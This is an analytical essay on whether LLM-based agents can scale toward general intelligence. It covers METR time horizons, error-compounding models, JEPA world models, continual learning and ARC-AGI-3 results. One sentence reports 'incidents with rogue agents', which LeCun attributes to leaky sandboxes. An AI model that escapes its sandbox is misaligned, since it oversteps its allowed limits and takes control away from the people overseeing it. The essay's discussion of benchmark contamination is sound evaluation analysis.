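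The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting the attempts at which people failed raised the horizons by 28–47%. When METR changed its tasks and testing software, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to the 3 hours 34 minutes in the table. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found a kink, between about 2 and 30 minutes, in the relation between how long tasks take people and how difficult they are for AI. Doubling the horizon from 5 minutes to 10 may therefore be a different achievement from doubling it from 5 hours to 10.

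The test also has too few tasks that the strongest models fail, and METR needs such tasks to estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time. Time Horizon 1.1 raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the new set "nearly saturated". When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

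In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that capabilities relevant to AI research and development are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, the update adds much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one task, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

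That result fits a limitation METR has acknowledged all along. Its older tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and agents do worse on messier ones. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Ramez Naam, argues that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overestimate what agents can do in real research. The chart is good evidence that agents can complete much longer programming tasks than before, but weaker evidence about work that no program can score.

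### Does an agent have a half-life?

Succeeding half the time is enough for some purposes, such as drafting code that a programmer will test, but many jobs need much higher reliability. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to convert an agent's horizon at one success rate into its horizon at another. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its chance of success then falls with task length as a radioactive substance decays over time, and the 50% horizon is the half-life. If the agent has a 50% chance of completing a one-day task, it has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

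This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. If h is the 50% horizon, the probability of success on a task of length t is 2^(−t/h). Setting that equal to a required success rate p gives

t = h · ln(p) / ln(0.5)

The 80% horizon is 0.322 times the 50% horizon, or about a third of it. The 99% horizon is 0.0145 times the 50% horizon, or about 1/69 of it. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, shortens the horizon by a factor of roughly ten.

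The model fitted the early data about as well as METR's own curve did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to the model's prediction given the noise. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them means failing the whole task, and that agents at the time were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

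Claude Opus 4.5 fits Ord's constant-failure-rate model much worse. On METR's original set of tasks, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes (rounded to 4 hours 50 in AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein). A constant failure rate would put its 80% horizon at about 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27 minutes, or 0.09 of the 50% horizon. Opus 4.5 did better than the model predicts on very long tasks and worse on short ones. Anyone who used the model to choose jobs that Opus 4.5 could do with 80% reliability would have set the maximum length more than three times too high.

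Ord has since withdrawn the constant rate. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds a second number, k, to the model:

p(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If k is 1, this is the half-life model. If k is below 1, the failure rate appears to fall as the task goes on. Hamilton found values around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people, so people's success drops off more slowly on very long tasks. A k of 0.6 doesn't fully explain the result for Opus 4.5, because it implies a ratio of 0.15, still well above Opus 4.5's 0.09. Ord points out that the data for any single model are noisy.

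The choice of curve makes a large difference at high reliability. With a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, the 99% horizon is about four minutes if k is 1 and about 15 seconds if k is 0.6. Ord reports that Hamilton's curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and that it's impossible to tell from the data which is right. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. An agent that fails once in 100 tasks would fail only about two of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1. If even 2% of those tasks were broken, a perfect agent would score 98% and appear to have no 99% horizon.

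The failure rate can fall with task length even if agents don't become more reliable after surviving the start. Suppose half of all tasks suit an agent and half don't. Its half-life is 20 hours on suitable tasks and 30 minutes on the others, and the failure rate is constant within each task. Across all tasks, its 50% horizon is about two hours and its 80% horizon about 21 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. The long tasks it completes are mostly suitable ones, so it seems to become more reliable as tasks get longer.

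METR found this kind of variety among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance at every task of that length, and trying again often won't help. An agent that is unreliable on average may still be useful if its employer can find out which tasks it always gets right.

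Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for Opus 4.5, METR's curve is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. Running the same task repeatedly gives more information. If the rate is constant within tasks, the chance that two separate runs of a one-hour task both succeed should equal the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds.

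For five leading models on METR's original tasks, two runs both succeeded more often than a constant or falling failure rate allows. This suggests that the failure rate rises as the task goes on, the opposite of Ord's revised view. Zhao cautions that this conclusion depends on assumptions the data can't verify, and that on the newer set of tasks the result changes with how METR obtained the human times. The pattern could also mean that human time is a loose measure of difficulty. To find out, researchers would have to watch agents do the same task at several lengths.

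### Models that read their own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment of this kind in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. To separate carrying out a plan from devising one, they gave the models the plan and all the facts they needed. Each model received a list of words with a number attached to each. In every turn it was given one or more of the words and had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. Each step was easy, and the only difficulty was doing many of them in a row.

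Larger models kept going for many more turns than smaller ones, even where the small ones were almost perfect on a single turn. Small differences in accuracy per step can make a large difference to how long a task a model can complete. If the error rate is constant and errors are never repaired, a model that gets 99% of its steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps, while one that gets 99.9% right has an even chance of completing 693. A test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point, and somebody looking only at that test might decide that progress had nearly stopped, which is the illusion the paper's title refers to.

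However, accuracy fell as the turns went by. Two possible causes were the growing length of the text and the model's own earlier errors. To test the second, Sinha and colleagues altered the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers were wrong. The more errors the record contained, the more likely the model was to make a new one at the same point in the task. This may be because the model was trained to continue text, and a record full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another.

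This effect is worse than LeCun's formula implies, because the formula assumes that an error leaves the risk at later steps unchanged. Getting the next step right isn't enough to recover, since the old mistake remains in the text and makes further mistakes more likely. Making models bigger didn't remove the effect, but reasoning models largely avoided it and could also carry out far more steps at once.

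That is good news for current agents, most of which use reasoning models, but the experiment used sums with one right answer. An agent on a real job may record a wrong explanation for why the code fails and then spend hours acting on it. A scaffold can reduce this risk by starting a fresh session with only the relevant information, if a person or program can tell what is true.

### A million steps without an error

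Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a system called MAKER that makes a fresh start at every move. They tested it on the Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle on which Apple's researchers had seen models collapse at seven or eight disks. With 20 disks, the solution takes just over a million moves, and one wrong move spoils it. MAKER made every move correctly.

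MAKER gives every move to a separate agent. Each agent receives the rule for choosing a move, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new position. It does not receive the long record of earlier work, so it cannot copy old mistakes from it.

The system also asks for each move several times and lets the answers vote. In the main version, a move wins when it is three votes ahead of its rivals. A simpler version, in which the first move to collect three votes wins, also solved the puzzle perfectly. Suppose a single answer is right 99.9% of the time, and that wrong answers always agree with one another, which is the worst case for a vote. The wrong move then reaches three votes first with a probability of

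q³ · (1 + 3p + 6p²)

where p is 0.999 and q is 0.001. The three terms in the brackets cover the cases in which the right move has collected no votes, one vote or two by then. The result is about one in 100 million. Without voting, the chance of a million-odd correct moves in a row would be less than 1 in 10⁴⁵⁵. With voting it is about 99%. The price is at least three calls to a model for every move, or more than three million calls.

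This calculation assumes that errors in the answers to a given step are independent. If a particular position confuses the model, most of the answers may contain the same mistake, and that mistake will win the vote. Meyerson and colleagues found that a few steps needed notably more rounds of voting than the rest. To address this, they use red-flagging, which means discarding answers that show signs of confusion, such as excessive length or the wrong format, before the vote.

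The experiment shows that a system built from fallible LLM steps need not fail over a million of them. It works because people had already solved the hard part, which was finding a rule that gives the right move in every position. With that rule, they could divide the whole job into tiny steps before it began. A short description of the disks also gives each new agent all the information it needs, and two correct answers look identical, so a program can count them as votes for the same move.

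Fixing an unfamiliar program offers few of these advantages. Nobody can list the steps in advance, because the next step depends on what the last search found. Two good programmers may write different repairs that both work, so counting identical answers would treat them as a disagreement. METR says that solving 1,000 separate one-hour problems doesn't count as a 1,000-hour task. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems. MAKER's million moves are therefore poor evidence that an agent could work for a month on such a problem.

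Part of the method still applies. An agent can't put every edit to a vote, but it can run the tests after each one and undo the edit if they fail, as coding agents already do. Errors build up most easily in work where answers can't be compared for a vote and there is no test to run, such as choosing a direction for research. The first sign of a bad step there may come months later.

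## Can a model trained mainly on text understand the physical world and keep learning?

LeCun's main objection to LLMs is that they learn mainly from text; compounding errors are a small part of his case. In The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026), he says that no robot can yet do what a ten-year-old can, and that no car is fully self-driving, although any teenager can learn to drive in a few hours. He concludes that language turned out to be easy, unlike the real world.

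LeCun told Wired that LLMs are getting really good at writing code, but that this will not lead to human-level intelligence "at all", as reported in The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. He also blames this year's incidents with rogue agents on leaky sandboxes, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*.

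### Three objections to learning from text

LeCun's first objection is that text contains too little information. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) covers a conference where he argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. He had made a rough estimate in earlier talks. A large LLM trains on about 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each, or 9 × 10¹³ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry two million bytes a second, the child has received 16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes, slightly more than the LLM.

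But bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. One second of looking at a wall is almost identical to the next, whereas text contains what people thought worth writing down. Children born blind also grow up intelligent, though they still have touch and hearing.

Another objection is that the way language models predict text doesn't work well for video. Suppose a ball on a ridge is equally likely to roll left or right. A language model can give "left" and "right" a probability of 0.5 each. A video model can't list every possible next frame, because the number of possible colour images of just 256 by 256 pixels has more than 470,000 digits. If it instead predicts one frame and training penalises the squared error of each pixel, its best answer is the average of the two futures, with a faint ball on each side. AMI Labs, the company LeCun founded after leaving Meta, says that much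 sensor data is unpredictable and that generative approaches don't work well on it (launch statement, copied in Conffab's *AMI Labs*, 2026).

This is too strong as a general claim, because modern video generators avoid the blur by sampling one possible future instead of averaging them all. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) presents a transformer that generates up to a minute of video from a few images, and the company says the scenes stay consistent in three dimensions. The better version of LeCun's objection is that a robot doesn't need to predict every leaf on a tree to walk past it.

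His remaining objection is that planning requires a world model, an internal representation that a system can use to predict the effects of its actions. Hardly anyone disputes this, but people disagree about whether LLMs already have one.

Self-driving cars are a weak example for LeCun's argument. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* points out that Waymo's cars don't run on LLMs and learn from real and simulated driving, yet have needed more than 200 million miles on the road and billions of virtual miles. Their slow progress suggests that machines in general learn far less efficiently from experience than people do, whether or not that experience is text.

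### How a JEPA works

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It has two main parts. An encoder turns an image or video clip into a list of numbers, called a representation, and a predictor estimates the representation of something the encoder hasn't received. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a JEPA on video by hiding patches of each clip and minimising

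|P(E(x)) − E′(y)|

where x is the clip with patches hidden, y is the complete clip, E is the encoder, P is the predictor and E′ is a slowly updated copy of the encoder. Only the hidden patches count towards the error. Since the error is in the representation and not in the pixels, the encoder can drop details that nobody could predict, such as the position of each blade of grass, and keep the path of a moving ball.

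The model can make perfect predictions without learning anything useful if its encoder outputs the same numbers for every clip. Researchers call this collapse. V-JEPA 2 uses the slow copy to prevent it. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) add a penalty to the training objective that grows when the representations of different frames are not spread out in a bell curve. Their model has only 15 million weights and trains in a few hours on one graphics chip, but they tested its planning only on simulated tasks such as pushing a block.

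The encoder and predictor in both systems are transformers. So LeCun's objection is to what LLMs learn to predict, not to the transformer itself, and none of the theorems about transformers support it.

### What V-JEPA 2 did on robots

Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on under 62 hours of video of a robot arm. This predictor takes the current representation, the arm's position and a proposed movement, and predicts the next representation.

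A person gives the arm a task by supplying a photograph of the goal. The system tries 800 possible movements in the predictor, keeps those whose predicted results come closest to the photograph, and samples new movements similar to them. After ten rounds, the arm makes the best movement, the camera takes a new picture, and planning starts again. Each movement takes 16 seconds to plan.

The comparison below is with Octo, a robot model that imitates demonstrations. The figures are averages over ten trials of each task in each of two labs, neither of which was in the training data.

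| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

These results support the idea that planning with a world model can beat imitation, at least for cups and boxes on a table. Assran and colleagues also adapted Cosmos, a model that generates video, to plan movements in the same way. It took four minutes per movement and never picked up and placed either object. That fits LeCun's view that predicting pixels wastes effort, but the comparison comes from the team that built V-JEPA 2, which believed it was the first to try Cosmos on this task.

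The arm also relied heavily on human help. For picking and placing, people supplied photographs of two intermediate stages as well as the goal, and they tried several camera positions by hand until one worked. Assran and colleagues admit that the model's predictions get less accurate the further ahead it feeds them back into itself. LeCun raises the same objection to LLMs. The robot compensates by taking a new picture after every movement, much as a coding agent reruns the tests after every edit.

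The experiment also counts against the argument from bytes. The model was trained on a million hours of video, more than 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, yet the arm grasped the box in only one trial out of four. A shortage of hours therefore can't be the main reason that toddlers are better at grasping things, though the video was low-resolution and the model couldn't act on what was in it.

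### What AMI Labs has shown so far

AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* noted that the company had no product or research result of its own at the time. FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs*, which covers events up to August, lists theoretical papers but no released model or demonstration. In September, one of the company's vice presidents said it was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report.

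V-JEPA 2 came from Meta, so we can learn little about AMI from it. But AMI never promised quick results. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said at the launch that it would begin with fundamental research and couldn't release a product in three months, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding to build*. He has also called world models complementary to LLMs, a much milder position than LeCun's.

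LeCun's own recent research identifies a limit of world models. In *Counterfactual World Models*, a November 2026 preprint, he and two colleagues consider a boat that chooses a heading and then meets a hidden current. They prove that a world model trained only on what did happen can't determine on its own where the boat would have ended up on a different heading in the same current, however much data it has. Each record shows only one heading. A current that pushes the boat far on that heading might push it far or only a little on another, and both possibilities can produce exactly the same records.

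The solution is to correct the model's predictions using the observed result. Suppose the model predicts that the boat will drift 10 metres on the first heading and 4 on the second, but it actually drifts 13 on the first. Adding the 3-metre error to the second prediction gives an estimate of 7 metres for the second heading. This works when the current and the motor act as separate forces over a short time, but not for a worn motor that delivers only part of each command. In four simulators, the method raised the share of variation that the model explained from 38–46% to 86–96%. An agent that can make such estimates can tell a bad decision from bad luck. The theorem also means that replacing text with video would not be enough to give a system this ability.

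### Sutton's different objection

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, also thinks LLMs are the wrong route, but for a different reason. His essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) argues that general methods that exploit computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Many people cite the essay in support of LLMs, but Sutton thinks LLMs depend too much on human knowledge to be a good example of its lesson.

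In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Richard Sutton argued that an LLM learns to predict what a person would say rather than what would happen. He doesn't count predicting the next word as a goal, because the prediction changes nothing in the world. Without a goal, he argued, no action is better than another, and the system has nothing to learn from the consequences.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose agents that learn over long periods instead of in short, separate episodes, act in their environment, and get their rewards from what happens there. For example, someone who judges a cake by its recipe can reward only what people already believe about baking, but someone who eats the cake supplies new information. Silver and Sutton also want agents to reason in ways that people haven't taught them. They point out that an agent trained to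 imitate human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physics with spirits.

Their best example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written, then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning, with a program to check them.

This example also shows that current LLMs have moved in Sutton's direction. When a coding agent's training rewards it for passing tests, the agent has a goal and learns from consequences, so "LLMs only imitate" now describes only the first stage of training. Still, people choose the tasks, most of the rewards come from work that a program can check, and the learning stops before customers get the model.

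LeCun and Sutton disagree less than their slogans suggest. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) propose a design in which one system learns by observing, another learns by acting, and a control system switches between them.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, argues against relying on scale alone but leaves open what further research will find. He calls 2020 to 2025 the "age of scaling" and says the field is now back in an age of research, "just with big computers", as Transformer quotes him. He has also said that current models generalise far worse than people do.

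Another rival is neurosymbolic AI, whose best-known advocate is Gary Marcus. It combines neural networks with explicit rules and logic. The network suggests steps, and a symbolic program works out or checks what follows. AlphaProof also fits this description. An LLM agent that writes and runs a program fits it to some extent, so it is hard to say whether the success of such agents counts for or against the neurosymbolic camp.

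### Do models that predict sequences build world models?

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) tested this directly by training a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Nobody gave it the rules or a picture of the board, but it learned to produce legal moves almost every time.

To find out how, they trained probes, which are small networks that predict the contents of each square from the transformer's internal numbers. The probes were right about 98% of the time, and did far worse on an untrained transformer. Their accuracy alone doesn't prove that the transformer uses this information, so the researchers altered the internal numbers to flip a piece on the board. The predicted moves changed to fit the new position. This is good evidence that the transformer has a world model, though only of a 64-square board.

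Vafa, Chen and colleagues used a stricter test in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in New York. Two routes that reach the same junction and have the same destination should allow the same next turns. The transformers often treated them differently, even though nearly all the turns they gave were legal. When the researchers reconstructed the map implied by the answers, it contained impossible streets, some of which ran over others. Forcing a detour at about 1% of turns cut the success rate of a model trained on shortest routes from nearly 100% to about two thirds.

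Models trained on random trips coped much better with detours. The same was true in Othello, where a transformer trained on random games did well on the stricter test and one trained on tournament games did badly. Expert behaviour covers only a small part of what can happen, so a model can imitate it without learning the rest. This gives some support to Sutton's view, since an agent that explores would produce more varied data.

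Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the force between two bodies, which Newton's law gives as proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the bodies' masses and r is the distance between them. The transformer's predictions fitted a nonsensical formula instead, and the formula changed with the sample of solar systems. The transformer had learned shortcuts that worked for orbits, not the law that explains them. Leading LLMs of 2025 failed a version of the same test.

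The three experiments are compatible. A sequence model can form an accurate world model, but it can also predict accurately without one. For an agent, lacking an accurate world model matters most when something unusual happens, such as a road closure. It matters less when the agent can look up a map or run a program that contains Newton's law, and commercial LLMs have also been trained on plenty of physics textbooks.

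### Why LLMs don't learn on the job

People usually get much better at a job over their first six months, but an LLM's weights stay the same over that time. Companies keep the weights fixed partly for convenience, since one set can serve millions of customers, and partly for privacy, since a model that learned from one customer's files might reveal them to another. Fixed weights also help with safety testing, because if the weights changed every night, the model in use would no longer be the one that was tested.

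Continual learning also faces a technical obstacle called catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material erases old abilities. For example, suppose a model has two weights, both equal to 1, and its output is w₁ · a + w₂ · b for inputs a and b. For inputs (1, 1) it correctly gives 2. Training it to give 3 for inputs (1, 0) raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ unchanged, because only w₁ affects that answer. The model now gives 4 for (1, 1) instead of 2. Weights of 3 and −1 would give both correct answers, but training on the new example alone does not move w₂ to −1.

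Mixing old examples into the new training keeps a model from forgetting what it learned earlier, but a large model was trained on trillions of tokens of old examples. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, gave a model a large set of memory slots and updated only those that were unusually active on the new facts. Its score on a test of older knowledge fell by 11%, compared with 89% when they retrained all the weights. Behrouz and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, let different parts of a network change at different speeds, so that some adapt quickly while others preserve older knowledge. Both groups used models far smaller than those companies sell.

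Agents mostly work around the problem by keeping recent events in a long input, carrying facts between sessions in written notes, and retrieving relevant documents. A context window of a million tokens holds about 80 hours of continuous speech. These methods are often enough for facts. An agent that reads "this client wants prices in euros" can follow the instruction at once, and a thousand copies of the agent can share the note.

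Skills are hard to write down. *Transformer* describes how AI researchers in the 1970s turned doctors' expertise into hundreds of if-then rules and lost whatever the doctors couldn't put into words. Patel makes a similar point in *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner* (2025), using the example of a saxophone teacher who lets a student try once, sends the student away at the first mistake, and gives written instructions to the next student, who has never played. He argues that no instructions would be good enough to teach someone the saxophone this way.

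Patel spent many hours trying to get LLMs to help with his podcast, and found them decent at tasks such as choosing clips but unable to improve with feedback as an employee would. He argues that people are valuable at work mainly because they build up context and learn from their failures, and that agents can't replace most workers until agents can do the same. He also thinks solving this problem would have dramatic effects, because copies of one model could learn thousands of jobs and pool what they learn.

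The saxophone comparison is slightly unfair, since much office work already relies on written instructions, and each new model, released every few months, can incorporate some lessons from the last. But a new model doesn't learn how a particular workplace operates, and the argument is convincing for jobs that depend on unwritten judgement. LeCun agrees about the need, and Fortune (2025) quotes him naming persistent memory among the aims of his new company.

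### What would count against each side

LeCun would be largely wrong if an agent built on an LLM could control a robot in unfamiliar kitchens after no more practice than a person needs. His case would also weaken if JEPA models planned no better than generative models with the same data and computing power. The case for LLMs would weaken if a JEPA system clearly beat them at physical tasks for a similar cost, or if larger LLMs kept failing tests like the taxi one while their scores on ordinary tests rose. FutureSearch gives a 15% chance that a world model will beat the leading LLMs on a recognised benchmark before 2028, though the forecaster admits to believing in LLMs.

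Sutton's view would look much stronger if a system that began without human text caught up with LLMs across many fields. It would look weaker if reinforcement learning kept giving LLMs abilities that nobody had demonstrated in writing, including in work that programs can't check.

Patel's claim is the easiest to test. An employer could give an agent with fixed weights and good notes the same job as a new employee for six months, with fresh tasks for both every month. If the agent improved as much as the employee, fixed weights would not be the obstacle he thinks they are. If it stopped improving after the first few weeks, better notes would probably not be enough.

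## Can these systems solve problems unlike those they were trained on?

An agent that can't get better at a job over six months may still be able to solve a new kind of problem within an hour. François Chollet, a co-founder of the ARC Prize Foundation, has built a series of tests of this ability. In his 2019 paper "On the Measure of Intelligence", he argued that skill at a task is a poor sign of intelligence, because developers can produce skill with enough training data or by building in the solution. For example, a program that can beat every chess grandmaster may be unable to learn draughts.

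Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at tasks it wasn't prepared for. Suppose two people reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after three hands and the other after 3,000. The first learned far more efficiently. An LLM is trained on trillions of tokens, so by this definition its skill at familiar tasks is little evidence of intelligence.

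### Puzzles without instructions

Chollet's first two tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, consist of puzzles on coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, before and after a change, and must find the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, the grid includes a key of coloured shapes with different numbers of holes. The shapes outside the key are all one colour, and the solver must recolour each to match the shape in the key that has the same number of holes. The solver has to work out from the example pairs that there is a key and that holes matter.

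*Schema* (2026) describes ARC-AGI-3 games as 64-by-64 grids whose rules and goals the player must discover by acting. One is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Unlike a grid puzzle, which presents all the evidence at the start, these games make the player gather it, and every experiment uses up an action.

The score depends on how many actions the agent takes. If people need h actions for a level and the agent needs a, the agent earns (h/a)² for that level, with a cap slightly above 1. An agent that takes twice as many actions as people earns 0.25, and one that takes ten times as many earns 0.01. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game with weights from 1 to 5, an agent that completes only the first three levels at human efficiency scores 6/15, or 40%. If it takes twice as many actions as people on those levels, it scores 10%. Thinking does not lower the score, as The Decoder's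 *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* points out, so the test measures how much experience an agent needs, not how much computation.

### The scores since March 2026

People given no instructions solved all 135 games before the launch in March 2026. The best model at launch scored 0.37%. The table gives later scores under the same standard conditions. The figures for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 come from Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and those for GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

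| Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (best at launch) | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% |

AI systems can now do well on the older tests too. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the winner of the 2025 competition, which limited computing power, scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. Opus 5, with no such limit, scored 90.4%.

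### One model, two scores

GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the two results come from different harnesses. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts the record when the conversation gets long.

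With the Standard harness, a model loses after every step whatever it didn't write down. Astra's best score under those conditions was 62.7%, but with the adapter it scored 96.7% even at the lowest setting for reasoning effort, so memory was clearly a large part of the difference. The same features tripled the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), and Sol reached 38.3% with them in OpenAI's own test. Its 7.8% came from ARC Prize's official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with that 7.8%, as some news reports did, therefore exaggerates the progress between the two models.

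A high score may reflect the harness, the software around a model, as well as the model itself. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rejects harnesses that contain knowledge about the test but accepts general features that every customer can use. With a harness that people had written for one known game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The people who wrote the harness had supplied much of the solution to the known game.

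OpenAI's adapter contains no game rules, so Astra must have worked them out, but it could apply them much better when the software kept its reasoning. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should succeed with the Standard harness too. That is demanding, since people don't lose their thoughts between moves, and anyone deploying an agent will use the best scaffold available. The 99.9% score is a better measure of what Astra can do as an agent, though the 62.7% score is better for comparing models.

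With the adapter, Astra also took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This baseline is the median number of actions among members of the public who finished the level. The Decoder's report on the launch gave a tougher baseline, the second-best of ten players, so the March and September scores may not be strictly comparable. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in the set, while ARC Prize paid its human testers less than $18 per completed game.

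Astra's notes are also relevant to whether LLMs can build world models. It wrote down the games' rules in its own shorthand and used them to plan sequences of moves. It did this with fixed weights, which shows that an LLM can learn during a session, at least when what it learns fits in its notes or stored reasoning.

ARC Prize still doesn't call Astra AGI. It said at the launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, and it points out that the games are small worlds with fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the real world. This is a fair reason, but it also exposes a weakness in using the series to measure general intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that such a test may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle, and notes that the test's authors control how it is revised. If every solved test leads to a harder one, passing is never accepted as full evidence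 of AGI, even though failing is treated as evidence against it.

### Practice and faulty tests

Astra's 99.9% comes from games that ARC Prize does not release to the public, so the model probably had not memorised their solutions. It may still have been trained on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) warns that even careful test sets become vulnerable when developers produce training data aimed at them. Opus 5, for example, was released after the format became public. Its improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. When one Witness game combined its rules in an unfamiliar way, Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8. These results are consistent with training on similar games, but one private test can't establish how Anthropic trained the model.

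Contamination is a more direct problem, in which test questions or their answers get into the training data. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 coding problems that people had screened for quality. OpenAI audited 138 of them that models often failed, and The Decoder described the results in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The audit found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. It also found that at least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions.

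The two faults can compound each other. Suppose an issue asks for a function that converts dates, and the hidden test accepts only a function named parse_date. A good programmer who picks another name fails, while a model that remembers the original repair uses the right name and passes. Rising scores near the top of such a test may therefore reflect better memory more than better programming. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

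### Problems that nobody had solved

Mathematicians can write problems that no model has seen, but their tests also contain mistakes. Tier 4 is the hardest, research-level part of FrontierMath, a set of problems from the research institute Epoch AI. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. Epoch later corrected errors affecting 42% of all FrontierMath problems. On the corrected Tier 4, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

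Those problems have known answers. An open problem is a better test of novelty because there is no existing solution to leak. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an LLM had resolved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls this the first somewhat famous problem that an LLM resolved.

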